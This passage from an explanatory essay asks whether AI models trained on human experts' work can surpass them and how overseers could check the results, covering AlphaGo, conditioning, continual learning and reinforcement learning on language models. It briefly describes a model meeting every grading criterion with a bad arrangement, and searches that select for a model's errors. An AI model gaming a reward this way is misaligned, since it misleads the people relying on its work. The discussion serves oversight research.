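A written intermediate step helps an overseer for the same reason. Suppose a model translates a letter from Faroese into Quechua, and nobody available speaks both. If the model translates by way of English, one person can check the English against the Faroese and another can check the Quechua against the English. If it translates directly, they have no text in common and would have to produce an English version themselves, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

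Two-step questions are unusually easy to split because their wording shows where one step ends and the next begins. Someone given only the answer "Xyphorian Starblossom" could still check it by asking the film expert for the screenwriter's name and then asking the prize expert about that person.

Professional advice is seldom divided so clearly. Suppose a model tells the bakery owner to sell her ovens in March, because a clause in her lease changes how a tax rule applies to her. If it doesn't explain this, her property lawyer will see no reason in the lease to sell then, and her tax lawyer, who hasn't read the lease, will see no reason either. They might talk her out of a good plan, or approve a bad one because neither finds a problem in their own field.

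If the model writes out its reasons, she can send the claim about the lease to one lawyer and the claim about the tax rule to the other. If both claims hold and the conclusion follows from them, she has checked the advice, even though neither lawyer could have vouched for all of it. Somebody still has to check that the parts fit together. The property lawyer may take the date of sale to be the day the parties sign, while the tax lawyer takes it to be the day the money arrives. Each could then approve a sentence that is wrong under the other's reading.

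Checking a plan by committee also doesn't give any one member an understanding of the whole plan. If the buyer asks to wait until May, no single member can say whether the plan still works. When the plan combines only two facts, one lawyer can explain the missing one to the other in a few minutes. But even excellent specialists may remain unable to understand a plan that combines forty facts from ten fields, some of which take years of study to appreciate.

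A model may also have no intermediate step to report. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Owain Evans describes two ways a model might draw a conclusion from facts it has learned. It may retrieve the facts and combine them when asked, or it may have combined them during training and only need to retrieve the conclusion. In the second case, any explanation the model gives is a reconstruction. Specialists can still check whether the reconstructed argument is sound, which may be enough for the bakery owner.

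### Whether a model can use everything at once

People disagree about whether a model that has learned from everyone can combine all that knowledge or can only draw on about as much as one person might have. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that human knowledge doesn't limit such a model, but concedes that extracting the combined knowledge may not be easy. One difficulty is that when a prompt reads like a confused student's work, the best prediction is what such a student would write next, however much the model knows.

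Another LessWrong post, *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn*, which Joar Skalse co-wrote, lists several guesses about what such a model contains. Skalse and his co-author had thought about the guesses for less than an hour and expected each to be wrong as it stood, but the guesses are useful because they lead to different predictions.

Two of them imply that the model uses roughly one person's knowledge at a time. The model might hold a separate imitation of each kind of person and pick one to suit the prompt. Or it might hold a map of possible human minds, where each position activates some knowledge and suppresses the rest. In either case, fine-tuning would mostly make the model imitate a slightly different person. It would be hard to produce a doctor who was also a first-rate tax lawyer this way, unless the training data contained someone similar.

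In the other guesses, the knowledge is in one place. One is that the model contains a single superhuman reasoner, plus a memorised list of the ways particular groups fall short of it. This could be the simplest way to represent many writers, since the model would store what they have in common only once. Fine-tuning could then remove these limits fairly quickly.

Another guess is that the model works out what the writer knows and believes, and therefore what she would say. Such a model could imagine writers who never existed. The post's example is a Zen Buddhist supporter of Donald Trump, even though every Trump supporter in the training data was a Christian. Further training could then lead the model to imagine a writer who knows everything and reasons very well. A last guess is that the model also thinks about mathematics or history for itself, and uses its understanding of people to decide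 how much of the result to show. The consequences would be much the same.

A large model has taken in more of Wikipedia, and more programming languages, than any person has. The strictest version of the human-sized view is therefore hard to believe, because it requires every possible prompt and every kind of further training to bring out only portions of that knowledge that match what some human knows. A weaker version is more plausible. Some knowledge may come out only when a prompt resembles the writing of people who have it, so no single prompt brings out everything.

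The experiments by Abreu and colleagues offer limited evidence on whether a model can combine what different specialists know. In the selection experiment, one small model answered questions from all the fields without being told which expert to imitate. But the simulated experts all wrote from the same templates, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would use differences in style, like those between real doctors and lawyers, to keep their knowledge separate. The two-step experiment is more informative. Even without differences in style, a model that could recall either of two facts on request usually failed to combine them in a single step.

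Other researchers have found similar failures. Abreu and colleagues cite Press and colleagues (2023), who found that larger language models were no less likely to get a compound question wrong after answering its parts correctly. They also cite Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024), whose findings suggest that larger models are better at recalling the first fact in a chain but not the second. *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* covers a simpler failure, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B can't answer "What is B?"

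These findings come from small or older models, and most of them concern answers given without written reasoning. Leading models now usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which is the remedy that worked best in the two-step experiment, so the older failures don't show that current models can't combine fields. They do suggest that a model combining many facts from different fields will probably need to write down some of the steps, and an overseer can pass those steps to specialists who can check them.

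## Predicting experts and extrapolating beyond them

Removing errors and pooling knowledge both start from something a demonstrator already had right. A model could go further if predicting what people write required it to learn things the writers didn't know.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that prediction does require this. He distinguishes imitators, which only have to produce text that looks human, from predictors, which have to guess what a particular person actually wrote next. He classes the GPT models behind ChatGPT as predictors because their training penalises them whenever they give the actual next word a low probability.

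One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8051 = 83 × 97". The person who made the list picked 83 and 97 and could multiply them by hand in a minute. A model that has read only "8051 =" has to find the factors. It could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until it reached 83, the 23rd prime. If the two primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a lifetime. So anybody with a laptop could write a list of products whose factors nobody could predict. If the list gave the factors first, the model would only have to multiply.

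Ordinary text can also be hard to predict for the same reason. A chemist writing the results section of a paper copies down what her instruments measured, but someone trying to predict those numbers would need to know how the chemicals behave. A journalist may report an election result that no one could have predicted. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with summing up the idea by saying that text is the shadow of the processes that caused it, so learning to predict text means learning to predict those processes.

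Yudkowsky applies this to mistakes as well. Making a slip in long division takes no skill, but predicting the exact slip a particular pupil will make requires knowing both the method and the pupil. He compares the model to an actress who accurately plays a muddled character but need not be as muddled herself. A model that writes like a mediocre tax lawyer may therefore have more knowledge than its writing shows.

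### What a real model learns

The argument refutes the claim that a model trained on human text can't exceed human level because humans wrote the text. It doesn't show that any real model exceeds that level, since a model can do quite well at a task without coming near a perfect score.

A reply to Yudkowsky makes this point with a variant of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the time, which doesn't show that she is a great mathematician.

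The loss formula shows that training can put very little pressure on a model to predict perfectly. A model that can't factor the product of two 300-digit primes has to guess the digits of the first prime, which adds about ln 10, or 2.3, to its loss per digit, or roughly 690 per entry. (It can then find the second prime by division.) Suppose a thousand such entries appear in a training set of ten trillion tokens. A model that learned to factor them all would lower its average loss by about 0.00000007 per token, far less than it could by predicting commas slightly better.

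A model has limited capacity and training time, so it learns whatever lowers the loss most efficiently. For many human errors, the most efficient method may be to reproduce the faulty reasoning that led to them. Random errors aren't worth predicting at all. Human brains also predict what they will see and hear, and that task has no upper limit either. But the difficulty of a task doesn't show what someone is capable of if they mostly fail at it, as people do when they try to predict lottery numbers.

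How much of a model's ability goes beyond human methods is therefore an empirical question, and another reply to Yudkowsky suggests a way to investigate it by comparing two forecasts. In the first, a model directly predicts how a news story will turn out. In the second, it predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take. If the first is better, the model has learned something about news that it doesn't get from following human reasoning. According to the reply, each approach should do better in some respects.

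An overseer can follow steps that a model has copied from humans, at least if she has their training, but a direct forecast comes with no steps to follow.

Even a model that has learned more than its demonstrators will normally write what they would have written. A model might need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history. But if it then plays his most likely move, it will play like Carlsen. Getting more than that from the model requires a question whose most likely continuation isn't a human's answer.

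### Patterns that people missed

Cunningham gives an example of how to do that. Suppose a model's training text includes centuries of astronomical observations, which contain a pattern that no astronomer has noticed. A user could ask the model, "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?", or have it complete an entry in an observation record that begins, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". The question invites the answer an astronomer would give, which relies on the astronomers' theory. The record entry continues with a measurement, so the best prediction is Venus's actual position.

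The model would notice the pattern only if it started from different assumptions. Many curves fit any finite set of observations, and a learner's prior assumptions determine which one it uses to fill the gaps. For example, Venus returns to nearly the same place in the sky on nearly the same date every eight years. If astronomers had never noticed this and always guessed that Venus would be close to where they last saw it, they would do badly after a month of cloud. A model more inclined to look for cycles could use the position from eight years earlier and be almost exactly right.

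Cunningham thinks this is another of the few ways imitation could reach his super-strong grade. It requires records of what happened, rather than of what people thought would happen. The model's assumptions also have to suit the subject better than the experts' do, which isn't guaranteed. For example, a model too inclined to find cycles will find spurious ones in share prices.

In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people because of better assumptions, but he thought image recognition might provide an example. A model trained on human labels could learn signs of a dog that people don't use, and so spot dogs that people miss. Benchmarks built on human labels would hide this, so he suggested testing models on new photographs of animals whose species is already known, or on pictures blurred after people have identified what is in them.

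An overseer can easily check the Venus prediction by looking at the sky on 16 June. She may not know why it was right, because the model only completed a sentence and didn't offer a theory. But she can ask for the position on every date for the next fifty years and plot the answers, which Cunningham points out could make the pattern easier for people to identify. With some work, people might come to understand this pattern, since the rule behind it is simple once someone has seen it, but they might never grasp one that depended on four hundred interacting measurements.

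### Judgments that experts can't explain

Cunningham's other route uses the tacit knowledge behind experts' judgments. If a model learns to predict those judgments accurately, it has in effect captured that knowledge. A program can then use the model to search for things the experts would judge excellent but wouldn't have thought of making.

He describes this with a linear model. Each object has features q₁ to qₚ, and each feature is either +1 (present) or −1 (absent). The expert's judgment of the object is

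a = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₚqₚ

The weights w are tacit. If you ask the expert what makes an object good, she reports a different set of weights, which make up her conscious theory.

Suppose the bakery owner hires a designer who rates flyers. Her tacit weights are 3 for a photograph of bread, −2 for a list of prices and 1 for handwritten lettering. She believes prices help, so her conscious weight for them is +2. She rates four flyers, and a model learns from the ratings.

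| Flyer | Photograph | Prices | Handwriting | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| B | no | yes | yes | −4 |
| C | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| D | no | no | yes | 0 |
| E | yes | no | yes | 6 (predicted) |

Flyers A and B differ only in the photograph, which is worth 6 points. B and D differ only in the prices, and removing them is worth 4. The model can therefore predict that flyer E, which nobody has made, will get a 6. On her own, the designer would have made flyer A. When she sees E, she prefers it, but she may be unable to say why.

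With three features there are only eight possible flyers, and she could have looked at them all. With thirty there are more than a billion, which is too many for her to look at, but a program can search through the model's predictions about them.

Cunningham thinks this reasonably describes how image generators work. A model first learns to match pictures to captions, and then a search produces a new picture to fit a given caption. In 2023 he judged that such programs roughly matched an average person at recognising what is in a picture but were far better at making one.

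A search of this kind also selects for the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly adds 10 points for purple lettering, the search will give every flyer purple lettering. The more options the search considers, the more likely the winner scored highest because of such a mistake. The designer would catch the purple flyers because she can still recognise a good flyer. Her judgment is a good test as long as the aim is to please people like her.

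An expert's approval is a worse test when the aim is something else, such as accuracy. An experienced doctor may reliably sense that a patient is about to get worse, and a model that captured this sense could be very useful. But her tacit judgment may also favour case notes with confident wording and tidy formatting. A search for the notes she would rate most highly will select for both, and she won't be able to tell which she is responding to. Tacit knowledge can let an overseer recognise good work, but it doesn't let her explain or audit her own approval.

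### Asking for a better expert

A simpler proposal is to ask the model for work by someone better than anyone it has learned from. Researchers call this conditioning: adding information to the prompt so that the model predicts what would follow if the information were true. For example, a prompt might open a chess game with a header listing the player's rating as 3500, or attribute a memo to an imaginary lawyer who has never lost a case.

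Conditioning does work within the range of the data, and a chess example shows why. Suppose that players in a certain position choose move A 70 per cent of the time and move B 30 per cent. They win half their games after A and 80 per cent after B. If each game in the training text begins by announcing the winner, the model can learn how often winners played B:

P(B | win) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.41

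Announcing a win at the start of the prompt therefore raises the probability of the better move from 30 to 41 per cent. If the program samples its moves from these probabilities, its chance of winning rises from 59 to about 62 per cent. Similar gains on later moves could add up. A low temperature wouldn't help in this position, because A, the worse move, is still more probable.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's argument went further and claimed that a good enough predictor would play superhuman chess if the prompt announced its victory in advance. As with the list of primes, the result comes before the work that led to it, so predicting the work means finding a way to reach the result. How far a real model can do this is again uncertain, since it may lower its loss adequately without learning to search for winning moves. The announcement can also mislead the model, because players sometimes win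 through their opponents' blunders. A model that assumes it will win may set a crude trap and rely on the opponent to fall into it.

Asking for a rating above any in the training data is different. Training on games by players rated 1200 or 1800 teaches the model how to continue such games, but if no training game had a header of 3500, the training loss doesn't penalise anything the model might do after one. The model might continue the trend and play better than anyone it has seen, play like the strongest players in its data, or treat the number as a misprint. All of these fit the training data equally well, so the outcome depends on the model's prior assumptions, as it did with Venus. No human has ever had a rating of 3500, but chess programs have, and if their games are in the data, the model can copy them and only appear to extrapolate.

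The nine Maia chess models, each trained on games by players near a different rating, show that a model can learn patterns specific to a skill level. Because they are separate models, they can't show what would happen if one model were asked to play at a rating above all nine. The same difficulty arises when a model is asked to write as an imagined author. It can plausibly combine a tax lawyer's knowledge with a doctor's, because it has examples of each. But it has no examples of a lawyer who is better than every real lawyer, and if a prompt introduces the author that way, the most likely continuation may be an ordinary memo in a more confident tone.

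That last possibility is bad for oversight. The bakery owner can tell that the memo sounds like the work of a great lawyer, as she asked, but not whether the reasoning has improved along with the tone.

### Whether imitation can capture learning

Human experts get better by studying, trying things and changing their minds, so a complete imitation of an expert would keep improving too. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that training on human work can't produce this. He says a model can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an introductory mathematics course. But he argues that it can't imitate how the person changes during that month, at least not well enough to keep learning for years in a subject that the training data doesn't cover.

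Byrnes's reason is that learning permanently changes the learner. Studying one chapter changes connections in a person's brain, and she uses the changed brain to understand the next. Developers normally stop adjusting a language model's parameters before people use it. After that, the model can still respond to the text in its context window. Byrnes accepts that a fixed model can mimic a few steps of learning this way, but he doesn't believe it can mimic millions of steps in which each builds on the last.

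Byrnes developed the argument in an exchange on LessWrong with Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo. He proposed a thought experiment about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero trains until its rating reaches 2500, the level of a human grandmaster, and then stops. A language-type model trains on the complete history of AlphaZero's improvement from 0 to 2500. The model is then frozen and asked to continue the history. The question is whether it could reach 3500, as AlphaZero itself could with further training.

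Byrnes felt very strongly that it couldn't, and Wyeth agreed that the claim was certainly false for present methods. They disagreed about future ones. Wyeth argues that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too. He expects that a future imitator could reach 3500 if it had access to the same simulated chessboard as AlphaZero and played about as many games. He also argues that somebody will have to solve continuous learning before AI systems can match people in general, and he sees no reason why the solution shouldn't also work for imitators.

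Byrnes replied that the solution might not involve imitation. If no human had ever played Go, an imitator would have nothing to copy, but AlphaZero could still learn the game. And if developers attach another learning method to an imitator, the result after a while is only partly an imitator. Wyeth answered that he meant a system whose only training objective is to match humans, including how they learn. Byrnes granted that this could work in principle if developers first wrote down a family of learning methods that included the human one, then used imitation to pick it out. Nobody has written down such a family.

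A third participant thought Byrnes overestimated how hard it is to get a language model to do what AlphaZero does. A Go board has 361 points, so a model could write out a position and its estimated values in several hundred tokens, and fit about 200 positions into a context window of 200,000 tokens. That is enough to consider 14 moves and 14 replies to each. The model could use these positions to improve its estimate of the original one, and further training could build the improvement into its parameters. Byrnes didn't particularly disagree, since the scheme changes the parameters as it goes, which he had claimed was necessary.

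Several people who commented on Byrnes's post thought that a model with fixed parameters might manage by taking notes. He answered with another thought experiment, in which everything related to linear algebra is removed from a model's training data and some linear algebra textbooks are then put in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't build on what the books contain, and that it would understand its own notes no better than the textbooks. The model processes the text through a fixed number of layers to choose each new word, and he thinks that this is too few to get from knowing nothing about matrices to understanding ideas that depend on them.

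One commenter replied that a good note can save the model from repeating earlier thinking. The model could write a plain explanation of a matrix, use it to understand the next idea, and then write an explanation of that idea too. The commenter also thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes that suit it. Nobody in the discussion had run the linear algebra experiment, so this part of the dispute rests on intuitions about what a fixed network can absorb.

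The existing experiments on imitating a learner are inconclusive. Another commenter cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a model learned from the recorded progress of a program that was using reinforcement learning to master a control task. The model then improved faster than that program had. Byrnes objected that this doesn't necessarily show the model learned how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game opponent, and then does it in two, may have learned only how to beat that opponent. He thought a better test would be to cut off the recording while the program is still improving and see whether the imitator's score keeps rising past anything in the recording. The commenter conceded that the result he had cited didn't show this, but still thought the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks might be some evidence.

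Byrnes's argument is about what imitation alone can do. He doesn't claim that language models can't become superhuman, and developers now train leading models in other ways as well. The dispute also doesn't settle whether an imitator would be safe. Cohen and Hutter argue on other grounds that it would be.

The answer affects how far a pure imitator could get ahead of the best experts. If Byrnes is right, the model stops advancing when its training ends, so experts can take as long as they need to study anything it does that they don't understand. If Wyeth is right, developers could eventually run a faithful copy of a good researcher at a hundred times human speed. After one month, the copy would have done about eight years of extra study, and the researcher's colleagues might need years to follow its work, even if it was no more gifted than she was.

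## Adding rewards to imitation

Adding a reward to imitation can lead a model to do things that none of its demonstrators would have tried. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is a good example because its developers measured how well it played with and without each of its parts.

### AlphaGo's imitation and self-play

AlphaGo began by imitating human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training a network to predict players' next moves, using about 30 million positions from the games of players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top ranks on an online Go server. On positions it hadn't seen, the network predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time.

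A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, earning +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made its moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. This rewarded even the bad moves in won games, but over about 1.3 million games, bad moves appeared more often in losses. After a day of training, the network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original, which had been trained only to imitate. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* put its strength at about 3 dan, still well below the players whose games the original had learned from.

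Neither network looked ahead. To add lookahead, the developers generated 30 million more games of self-play, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the winner. When AlphaGo chooses a move, it simulates thousands of continuations. It uses the imitation network to suggest moves to try, and evaluates the resulting positions by combining the value network's prediction with the result of quick, rough play to the end of the game.

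| Player | Looks ahead | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | no | 1517 |
| Crazy Stone, an earlier program ranked 6 dan | yes | 1929 |
| AlphaGo with a cruder network suggesting moves | yes | 2077 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | yes | 2890 |
| Fan Hui, the European champion | – | 2908 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | yes | 3140 |

On this scale, a player 230 points ahead wins about 79 per cent of the time. The imitation network alone was weaker than a 6 dan program, so it was probably still weaker than the players it learned from. But it was very useful inside the search, where replacing it with something cruder lowered AlphaGo's rating by about 800 points. AlphaGo also played better when the imitation network suggested moves than when the self-play network did, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because humans consider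 a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

In October 2015, the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines beat Fan Hui by five games to none. Fan won two of five faster, informal games.

### Move 37

In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, which professionals would not normally consider in that position. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

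The search rule shows how a program that gets its suggestions from human games can arrive at such a move. At each point, AlphaGo next simulates the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(all simulations so far) / (1 + simulations of this move)

Q is the average result of the move's simulations so far, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. P is the imitation network's probability for the move, and c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. If P is one in 10,000 and AlphaGo hasn't tried the move yet, the second term is 0.05 after 10,000 simulations of other moves and 0.5 after a million. So a long enough search will try a move that experts almost never play. If the continuations go well, Q rises and AlphaGo keeps simulating the move. At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the move it has simulated most.

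A professional who had to approve each of AlphaGo's moves might well have refused this one. Winning the game doesn't prove the move was good, since players can win despite mistakes. A long record of wins shows that the program is strong, which is a reason to trust its moves in general, but it doesn't explain any of them. Experts can sometimes work out why a move was good afterwards. In one of the informal games, Fan Hui played a reply that AlphaGo hadn't predicted, and said in his commentary that he preferred the one it had.

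### AlphaGo Zero

The next program did without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which knew the rules and started by playing at random. It has one network, which gives both a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which yield a better set of move probabilities, π. Training then reduces

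(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where z is the actual result, +1 or −1, and the sum runs over the possible moves a. (A further small term discourages overfitting.) The second part is the same cross-entropy loss that trains a language model on human text, except that the demonstrator is now the program's own search. Looking ahead finds better moves than the network would choose at a glance. The network learns to choose those moves at a glance, and the next search starts from a better network.

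After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to none.

The developers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. This is fairly direct evidence that matching experts is not the same as playing well. The developers concluded more generally that expert data may limit how well systems trained to copy it can perform.

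A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5185. AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method but also learned from human games, was rated 4858 and lost to Zero 89 games to 11. Master was already far stronger than top professionals, having beaten them in all 60 of its online games. So starting from human games doesn't keep a program at human level if it can then learn from results.

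AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred some that nobody had known. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

Go suits this method unusually well. A program can play millions of games to the end, and counting the points settles who won. Even two players moving at random produce a winner, so the program can learn from its first game. A tax adviser working on the sale of a bakery can't repeat the sale to see which approach turns out best.

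### Inferring the aim from demonstrations

When nobody can write down a reward, a program may be able to infer one from demonstrations and then pursue it better than the demonstrator did, as Christiano's liberal learner does.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain et al., 2026) applies the idea to people who know what they want a robot to do but have to show it through awkward controls. With a typical joystick, the operator has to switch modes to move a robot arm along different axes, so she demonstrates one short movement after another. A robot that copies her actions will be just as slow, even though its arm could make all those movements at once.

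The method trains a network to estimate how far each state is from the goal, without using the demonstrator's actions. The network learns to give each state in a demonstration the value δᵈ, where d is the number of steps left and δ is slightly less than 1. If δ is 0.98, a state 60 steps from the end has a value of 0.30 and one 10 steps from the end has 0.82. The robot gets a reward when it moves to a state of higher value, however it gets there.

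Earlier methods of this type gave a value near zero to any state missing from the demonstrations, which penalised the robot for trying a shortcut. Li and colleagues fill in the missing values instead. Suppose the arm leaves the demonstrated path 60 steps from the end, and five movements later rejoins it 10 steps from the end. The method treats the four states in between as 50, 40, 30 and 20 steps from the end. It does this only when confidence in the network's estimates for both ends of the shortcut is high, meaning that the estimates hardly change when random parts of the network are repeatedly switched off. Because earlier rewards count for more, the arm learns to take the shortcut.

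On a real robot arm, the method finished a task in 11 seconds, ten times faster than plain imitation. (An earlier version of the paper gives 12 seconds, against 100, for picking up and placing an object.) The operator who demonstrated the task presumably knew how to do it faster, and she can see whether the object is in the right place, so the robot outperforms her without doing anything she can't follow.

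But the method can give the wrong explanation for the operator's path. Li and colleagues include safety among the things that can constrain a demonstrator. The robot should take a shorter path if the operator steered round a glass of water because the joystick forced her to, but not if she did it to avoid spilling the water on a laptop. The recorded path could look the same in both cases.

*Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to improve on demonstrators without guessing how they weigh one aim against another. The paper calls a way of doing a task superhuman if it does better than every human demonstration on every measure in a list.

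Suppose the bakery's deliveries have two costs, time and fuel. One driver takes 30 minutes and 3 litres, and another takes 40 minutes and 2 litres. A route that takes 28 minutes and 1.9 litres beats both drivers on both measures. The owner doesn't need to say how much she cares about each, because for any positive weights w₁ and w₂

w₁ · 28 + w₂ · 1.9 < w₁ · 30 + w₂ · 3

and the same holds against the second driver. If the best available route takes 29 minutes and 2.5 litres, it beats only the first driver on both measures, so it is superhuman relative to 50 per cent of the demonstrations.

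The training minimises subdominance, Ziebart and colleagues' term for how far the program falls short of beating the demonstrations by a margin on each measure. A driver who takes 90 minutes and uses 8 litres of fuel adds nothing to the total, because any decent route beats him easily. Bad demonstrations therefore have little influence. When the researchers had people point at targets with a computer cursor, a few odd demonstrations badly distorted the results of an older method that tries to explain every demonstration. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) extends the approach to tasks where nobody can calculate the best course of action. Its example is a landing both smoother and closer to the target than the one demonstrated.

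Christiano expected his conservative learner, which faced a similar test, to end up copying the expert. A learner judged by only two standards has plenty of room to do better, but a longer list of standards leaves less. Ziebart and colleagues point out that with enough demonstrations there may be no superhuman option left. A short list, however, ignores anything left off it, so a quick, frugal delivery route would beat both drivers even if it woke the street at five in the morning.

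### What experts supply to language models

Language model training follows the same order as AlphaGo's. Pre-training and fine-tuning correspond to learning to predict human moves. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards corresponds to playing to win, with an automatic check in place of the final score. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if it passes the check, for instance by reaching the known answer to a mathematics problem, and 0 if it fails.

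A model needs an expert's worked answers to imitate her, but to learn from a verifiable reward it needs only problems she has set and a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. One model that Yue and colleagues tested in the study discussed below had trained this way on 12,000 programming exercises. Where no program can check the result, an expert can write grading criteria, and another language model can mark the attempts against them.

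| The expert supplies | The model learns to produce | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Worked answers | what she would have written | how well she does the work |
| Tasks with an automatic check | whatever passes the check | how well the check captures success |
| Grading criteria | whatever the marker scores highly | what she thought to write down, and how well the marker applies it |

A tax lawyer might write that a good answer "names the relief that applies to the sale" and "gives the deadline for claiming it", and the model is rewarded for meeting these criteria. The method is attractive because the model can find an arrangement she wouldn't have thought of. But it can also meet every criterion with a bad arrangement that she didn't think to rule out. Rewards can also come from people's ratings, which creates other problems.

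An expert can set problems she couldn't solve herself. For example, writing tests for a fast sorting program is much easier than inventing a faster way to sort. Her skill at the work then no longer limits the model, but her ability to define success still does.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

AlphaGo Zero clearly learned things that no one had taught it. It is less clear that language models do the same, because reinforcement learning might only make them more reliable at what they could already do.

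Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem, and it passes if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that gets a problem right once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@256 of 92 per cent. If it has no chance of getting the problem right, more attempts don't help. With a large k, pass@k therefore indicates which problems a model can solve, even if only rarely.

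The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as it trained on competition mathematics. The first pair of columns covers new problems from the same collection, and the second covers MATH500, a separate and easier test.

| Training steps | Competition, 1 attempt | Competition, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
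|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After training, a single attempt was much more likely to succeed, but the range of problems the model could solve shrank a little. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. In a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the original model solved 23 at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved.

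With so many attempts, some of the right answers could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers to a set of school mathematics problems. The original model reasoned properly in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved there, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a guess will seldom pass a whole set of tests.

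They also found, in a test on only two problems, that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the original might have written them itself. They concluded that the original model limits what the trained one can reason out.

Their explanation is that a language model has far more possible outputs than a Go program has moves. A model producing random text would almost never solve a competition problem, so it has to start from attempts that resemble human text. Its outputs then become less varied as training favors the attempts that succeed, much as happened with AlphaGo's self-play network. Making the trained model's output more random recovered only part of the loss.

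Imitation did better by this measure. A small model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, could solve many problems that it couldn't solve before. It could copy steps that it would rarely have produced on its own.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, training with a reliable reward can correct a misconception the demonstrators share, which a majority vote can't. Only right answers are rewarded, so they can become the model's usual answers even if they started in the minority. A model trained on expert work could outperform all its demonstrators this way without learning to write anything it had no chance of writing before.

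The limit they describe could be above human level. The original model might occasionally produce a solution that no person has found, perhaps by combining facts from different fields, and a reward could make it do that reliably too.

By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model past its original limits if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means working up from easy problems to hard ones. To see why the order could matter, suppose a problem needs two ideas, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting on each. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. But if it first practises on problems that need only one of the ideas, it will succeed often enough to earn rewards. Once it is 90 per cent reliable with each idea, it will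 solve the hard problem about 81 per cent of the time.

Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts one allows. One could say that a model that succeeds once in a million attempts already has the ability, but Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would succeed given an astronomical number of attempts. For anyone who has to supervise the model, a rise in its success rate from one in a million to four in five is enough to count as a new ability.

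Their results also come from fairly small models and short training. Generating more attempts per problem during training improved pass@k slightly, and they leave open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would overtake the original. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning of this kind, at this scale, mostly made existing abilities reliable. It is much weaker evidence of a permanent limit, and AlphaGo Zero is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning in general has such a limit.

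Reliability matters a lot to the bakery owner because if a model gives her 256 tax plans and one is right, she can't tell which. Pass@256 describes what she could get from the model only if she had a dependable way to check its answers, which she doesn't have for most professional advice.

### Why the credit is hard to assign

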